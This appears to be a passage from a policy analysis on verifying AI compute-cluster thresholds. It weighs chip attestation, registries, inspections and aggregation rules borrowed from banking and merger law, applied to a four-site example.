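To apply an aggregation rule to computing clusters, a regulator needs facts about both the machines and the companies. Attestation, in which hardware signs statements about itself that an outsider can check, can show that a chip is a genuine H100 and that a switch connects it to seven others. The regulator has to get the facts about companies from people and documents, because a chip contains no record of who owns the company that bought it, what a rental contract allows, or why a developer chose four sites instead of one.

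### Who can prove each fact

| Fact the rule needs | Best evidence | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A chip's identity and model | A report signed by the chip | In use |
| Firmware and security settings | The same report | In use |
| Links inside a server or rack | Signed reports from chips and switches | In use for 8 chips; the newest systems cover a rack of 72 |
| Links between racks, buildings and sites | Network records and inspections | Attestation only proposed |
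| Location | Signal timing, inspections | Timing tested on a few rented chips |
| Operations performed | A secure meter in the chip | Proposed |
| Which chips worked on one model | Job records, devices that monitor network traffic | Some records exist; devices proposed |
| Ownership and control | Share registers and company filings | Available, but not from hardware |
| The right to use the chips | Rental and supply contracts | Available, but not from hardware |
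| The purpose of a division | Internal documents and witnesses | Requires an investigation |

A cluster threshold requires less from the hardware than a training threshold does. Once a signed report proves that a chip is an H100, the regulator can look up the chip's speed and then needs to know only how many chips there are and how they are linked. A training threshold also requires a count of the operations performed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a meter in the chip could measure its activity, and the chip would sign the reading with a private key.

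The H100 already has performance counters, but Ansari considers them weak evidence when the chip's owner is dishonest, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. He cites an estimate that secure meters would take chip companies 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

### What chips can attest today

Current products attest servers and racks, which are much smaller than the clusters most of the rules cover. Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows how this works for a server with eight H100s and four switches. A program collects and checks signed evidence from the chips and then the switches, and then checks that the connections match the expected layout. Blackwell, the next generation of chips, also supports groups of up to eight, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow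 You Down*. The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

Ansari's survey described such protection as limited to single chips. These products cover groups of chips, but the groups are still far smaller than a large cluster. A site with 40,000 H100s has 5,000 servers of eight, and its owner could produce 5,000 valid attestations without proving that any two of the servers belong to the same cluster. The same number of chips in racks of 72 would still need 556 separate attestations.

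Securely joining separate components into one trusted system is an unsolved problem, which two Nvidia engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), listed among the industry's open challenges in a conference talk in June. Without a secure way to join them, a machine might pass a verifier's request to a chip elsewhere and return that chip's response as its own.

An attestation also covers only the moment of the check, which Nvidia says typically happens once, at startup. It doesn't show what the chip did afterwards or which other machines it worked with. Nvidia's free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, comes closer to what a regulator would need because it lists a company's chips across all its sites and can check their integrity every day. But the service is optional, and the integrity checks work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so they would exclude every H100 in the four-site example.

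Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the machine details the service records. These include each chip's serial number and the machine's network addresses, but not the legal owner or the customer renting the chip.

Companies other than Nvidia can take part in the checking. Intel (2026) offers a service that attests H100 and B200 chips together with the virtual machine using them. The evidence still depends on a signing key that Nvidia puts into each chip, so it may not satisfy a government that distrusts American suppliers.

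Software can examine chips that lack these features if the operator cooperates. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long each part of a rented chip took to reach different regions of its memory. The pattern of delays barely changed during six hours of heavy use. It differed between two chips, but they were different products. At a real site, the method would have to distinguish thousands of chips of the same model, and for that Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research.

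They also tested location by measuring how quickly a machine answered signals from 169 places around the world. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer limits how far away the machine can be. The test placed one chip within 44 km of its claimed data center. That is often precise enough to detect a false claim about which country a chip is in, but it can't tell neighboring sites apart.

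### A procedure for grouping chips

A regulator could combine the hardware and legal facts by treating chips as points and the links between them as lines. The procedure below is inferred from the rules in other fields and from the MIRI treaty, and no government has adopted it.

1. List every chip as a point, with its identity, its rated speed and the company entitled to use it.
2. Draw a line between two chips if an attested link lets them exchange data above a set speed.
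3. Start at any chip and follow its lines to other chips, then follow their lines, until no new chips appear. These chips form one connected group. Repeat from a chip outside the group until every chip belongs to one.
4. Add up the rated speeds of the chips in each group.
5. Add together the groups under common control.
6. Add together the groups shown to share a workload, whoever controls them.
7. Compare the totals with the limit.

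How lines are drawn in step 2 determines whether a landlord's tenants count as one cluster. A line between two chips should require network settings that let them exchange data, not just a physical path, so that tenants with separate networks remain separate. The landlord could change those settings quickly, so the regulator would also need to hear about changes between reports.

In step 5, the regulator should calculate a separate total for each controller. Suppose two rival developers each own half of a data center company. Under the American merger tests, both control it. If the regulator merged every group that had a controller in common, it would count all of the two rivals' chips as one cluster because of the shared company. With separate totals, the shared chips count toward both developers' totals, but each developer's other chips count only toward its own.

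The same applies to workloads in step 6. If a university contributes 10,000 chips to a developer's training run, those chips should count toward that run but not toward the developer's unrelated weather forecasting.

Evidence for step 6 is the hardest to get from hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would tap a cluster's network traffic and process it so that a verifier could later check it for undeclared work. Gateways at two sites might also reveal that both were training the same model. The device is only a schematic design, so for now a regulator would have to rely on developers' declarations and cloud providers' records.

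Operators may object that a map of their network would reveal trade secrets or show an attacker which equipment to target. The regulator doesn't need the whole map. An operator could carry out steps 2 to 4 with software approved by the regulator, then report only the size of each group and any fast lines leaving the site. The regulator needs the latter to match them with the lines arriving at other sites.

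*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar arrangement for rival states. Devices that both sides have examined would collect data from the chips, and a confidential analysis would show whether the chips' owner had followed the rules. Baker and colleagues expect that owners could get around such devices until researchers make substantial progress on them.

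### Running the procedure on four sites

The four-site example has a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s and 40,000 H100s at each site. With the server attestation available for H100s today, step 3 produces 20,000 groups of eight chips. Each has a capacity of

8 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s,

which is less than a 12,000th of the limit. Attested links alone would not reveal anything close to a reportable cluster.

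Network diagrams and an inspection could supply the missing lines within each site, giving four groups of about 0.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s each. Even if nobody has proved the links between the sites, step 5 can use share registers to join A, B and C under a 50 percent ownership test. Their total is 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so the duty applies without evidence about the fiber lines. If job records also show that site D is training the same model, step 6 raises the total to 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

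If secure attestation between sites existed and all the lines were fast enough, step 3 would already put the 160,000 chips into one group. The regulator would reach 1.6 × 10²⁰ without company records, but would still need those records to decide who had to report. With today's technology, the regulator relies more on share registers than on attested links to reach the result. Attestation mainly confirms which chips are present and helps the regulator avoid counting any twice.

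A site in another country would complicate the calculation, because a regulator may have no power to demand an attestation from a foreign company, even though the signature is equally easy to check anywhere. If C were abroad, the law could require the parent company to report it, much as EU merger rules count a group's worldwide sales. This would not work if C belonged to an independent foreign partner. The two countries would then need an agreement to exchange totals, and common chip identifiers to avoid counting the same chips twice. Barnett expects military sites to be particularly difficult, because governments may refuse to let rivals check them.

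### Chips and links that don't report

The procedure adds up only the hardware on its list. Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking declared computing and finding undeclared computing. Attestation is much better suited to the first task. A cloud customer uses it to check that a machine is as secure as the provider claims. But a developer near a compute threshold has a reason to claim less hardware than it has, and can do so without forging anything.

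In the example, the developer has 120,000 chips at sites A, B and C, and the limit is about 101,000. If it left 19,000 chips (about 16 percent) out of its report, it would fall below the limit under the ownership test, and every attestation it submitted could still be genuine.

Leaving out a link can have a larger effect, because one link may join tens of thousands of chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that network cards and switches have information only about the devices directly connected to them, so no single component can attest the layout of a whole cluster. They also warn that a few compromised devices could carry training results between clusters that appear to be separate. An attested link is therefore good evidence that two groups of chips can work together, but the lack of one does little to show that they can't.

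A chip registry could expose missing chips. The manufacturer would record each serial number and its first buyer, and owners would report later sales and disposals. If the registry listed 120,000 H100s for the developer's group and attestation reports covered only 101,000 of them, the regulator could ask where the other 19,000 were. Ansari thinks such a registry is possible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants were making advanced chips in 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes tracking chips as more promising than looking for data centers, because hidden buildings may be hard to find and developers can train one model across many sites.

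Chips that companies have already bought are harder to trace than new ones, especially if smugglers moved them without formal records. Public information covers only some of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) located 118,000 of the 475,000 to 855,000 H100s that public reports attributed to Microsoft at the end of 2024, or between 14 and 25 percent. The real coverage may be higher, because the comparison leaves out supercomputers whose chip type was unknown. Sellers' records could close much of this gap for companies that buy openly. Barnett notes that most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers, which makes a first inventory easier.

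Inspections can test whether the list for a known site is complete. Suppose the 19,000 unreported chips are spread evenly among the 120,000 at sites A, B and C. If an inspector checks the serial numbers of 20 chips chosen at random, the chance of finding no unreported chip is about

(101,000 ÷ 120,000)²⁰ ≈ 3 percent.

If the developer keeps the unreported chips in a building the inspector doesn't know about, the sample will not include them. To find hidden sites, Scher and colleagues would combine several sources, including power monitoring and intelligence work. Power measurements can also reveal undeclared work at a known site. If site C draws 40 MW but its declared jobs should need only 10 MW, the operator would need to account for the other 30 MW.

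O'Gara and colleagues describe a design that would make unreported chips less useful. Each chip would check another's identity before exchanging data with it and would communicate with no more than a permitted number of chips, so a chip outside the system could not easily join a large training run. But data might take a slower route through the servers' ordinary processors. The design, which remains a proposal, would also have to allow for broken chips being replaced often.

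### Borrowed rules that work for clusters

The judgments below are inferences from how the rules in banking, air pollution and merger law work in their own fields, because none of the attestation proposals above assesses those rules individually.

Certified filings are the part of merger law that transfers best, because they address the omissions that attestation can't detect. The hardware can show that every chip on a list is genuine, while a company officer certifies that the list is complete. It would also be useful to copy merger law's separate filings by buyer and seller. Chip sellers could report the serial numbers of the chips they had sold, and data center companies those of the chips they held, so that the regulator could compare the two lists. The penalty for a false certificate should increase with the size of the cluster, unlike the daily fine in American merger law.

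Certification would not work for every project. In what Kryś and colleagues call "decentralised training", members of the public contribute computers and no central organization coordinates them, so there may be nobody who could certify a complete list.

Banks add up cash transactions made "by or on behalf of" the same person, and this rule could also work for clusters if "by" were deleted. "On behalf of" is useful because it would combine the chips that a developer rents from several companies. "By" would group together a cloud provider's unrelated customers, because the provider's machines perform all of their work. Serial numbers would let the regulator count a chip once even if its owner and its user both reported it. The provider would still have to identify the customer, because the chip can't attest who is renting it.

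A lower reporting tier would help the regulator find the parts of a divided cluster. Banks report suspected structuring from $5,000, half the threshold for ordinary cash reports. A tier for clusters might begin at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s), a tenth of the main limit. A developer with 160,000 H100s could stay below the main limit by splitting them into two equal parts, but would need at least 16 parts to stay below the lower tier. Unlike banks, every operator above this tier should have to report whether or not splitting is suspected. They would all file the same short inventory, and only larger clusters would have further duties.

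Small operators may object to the extra work of an inventory, but it would be a minor expense for the owner of a cluster at the lower tier, which costs more than $300 million at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100. The objection is much stronger against the MIRI treaty's limit of 16 chips, which could cover a university laboratory. Automatic reports would reduce the work, but owners of older chips might have to list them by hand.

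### Borrowed rules that need changes

Common control is necessary for finding one developer's hardware, but its definition should include the power to decide what the chips run. A 50 percent ownership test would settle most cases, and presuming control when a smaller stake comes with an exclusive contract would add site D. Same-person aggregation would cover a company that rents chips without owning any part of the supplier. Because common control also groups unrelated work together, it suits an inventory better than duties about a particular model.

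The anti-avoidance clause transfers as a backup to an ordinary aggregation rule, and hardware records could provide new evidence for applying it. Suppose daily checks show that the fast line between two sites disappears before each quarterly report and returns the next day. One interruption might be maintenance, but a pattern over several quarters would justify asking for internal documents, which may show why the line was disconnected. If the purpose was to avoid the duty, the clause should let the regulator count the sites together without bringing a criminal case.

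### Borrowed rules that fail

Adjacency suits duties about noise or local electricity supply, but not duties about training, because distant chips can train one model. More precise location attestation would not solve this, because distance has little effect on the risk. Location is still useful for sending an inspector to the right building and deciding which country's law applies.

The two-year window from EU merger law also fails in its original form. A company that bought 60,000 H100s three years ago and another 60,000 last month has 120,000 now, so a cluster threshold should count them all. A training threshold doesn't need the window either, since the EU and California already count earlier computation without a time limit.

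A different kind of look-back would help with temporary changes in how chips are connected. The regulator could count the largest group connected at any time during the previous quarter, instead of the group connected on the reporting date. This would require dated records of the links, which a single check at startup doesn't provide.

The purpose offense, modeled on the crime of structuring, is a poor way to find divided clusters. Attestation can't prove a motive, and the seizures of lawful cash show how harsh such an offense can become. A narrower offense of knowingly leaving chips or links off a certified list, or tampering with the hardware that signs the reports, would suit clusters better. Prosecutors would still have to prove that an omission was deliberate, but a developer could build at four sites for any reason as long as it reported all four.
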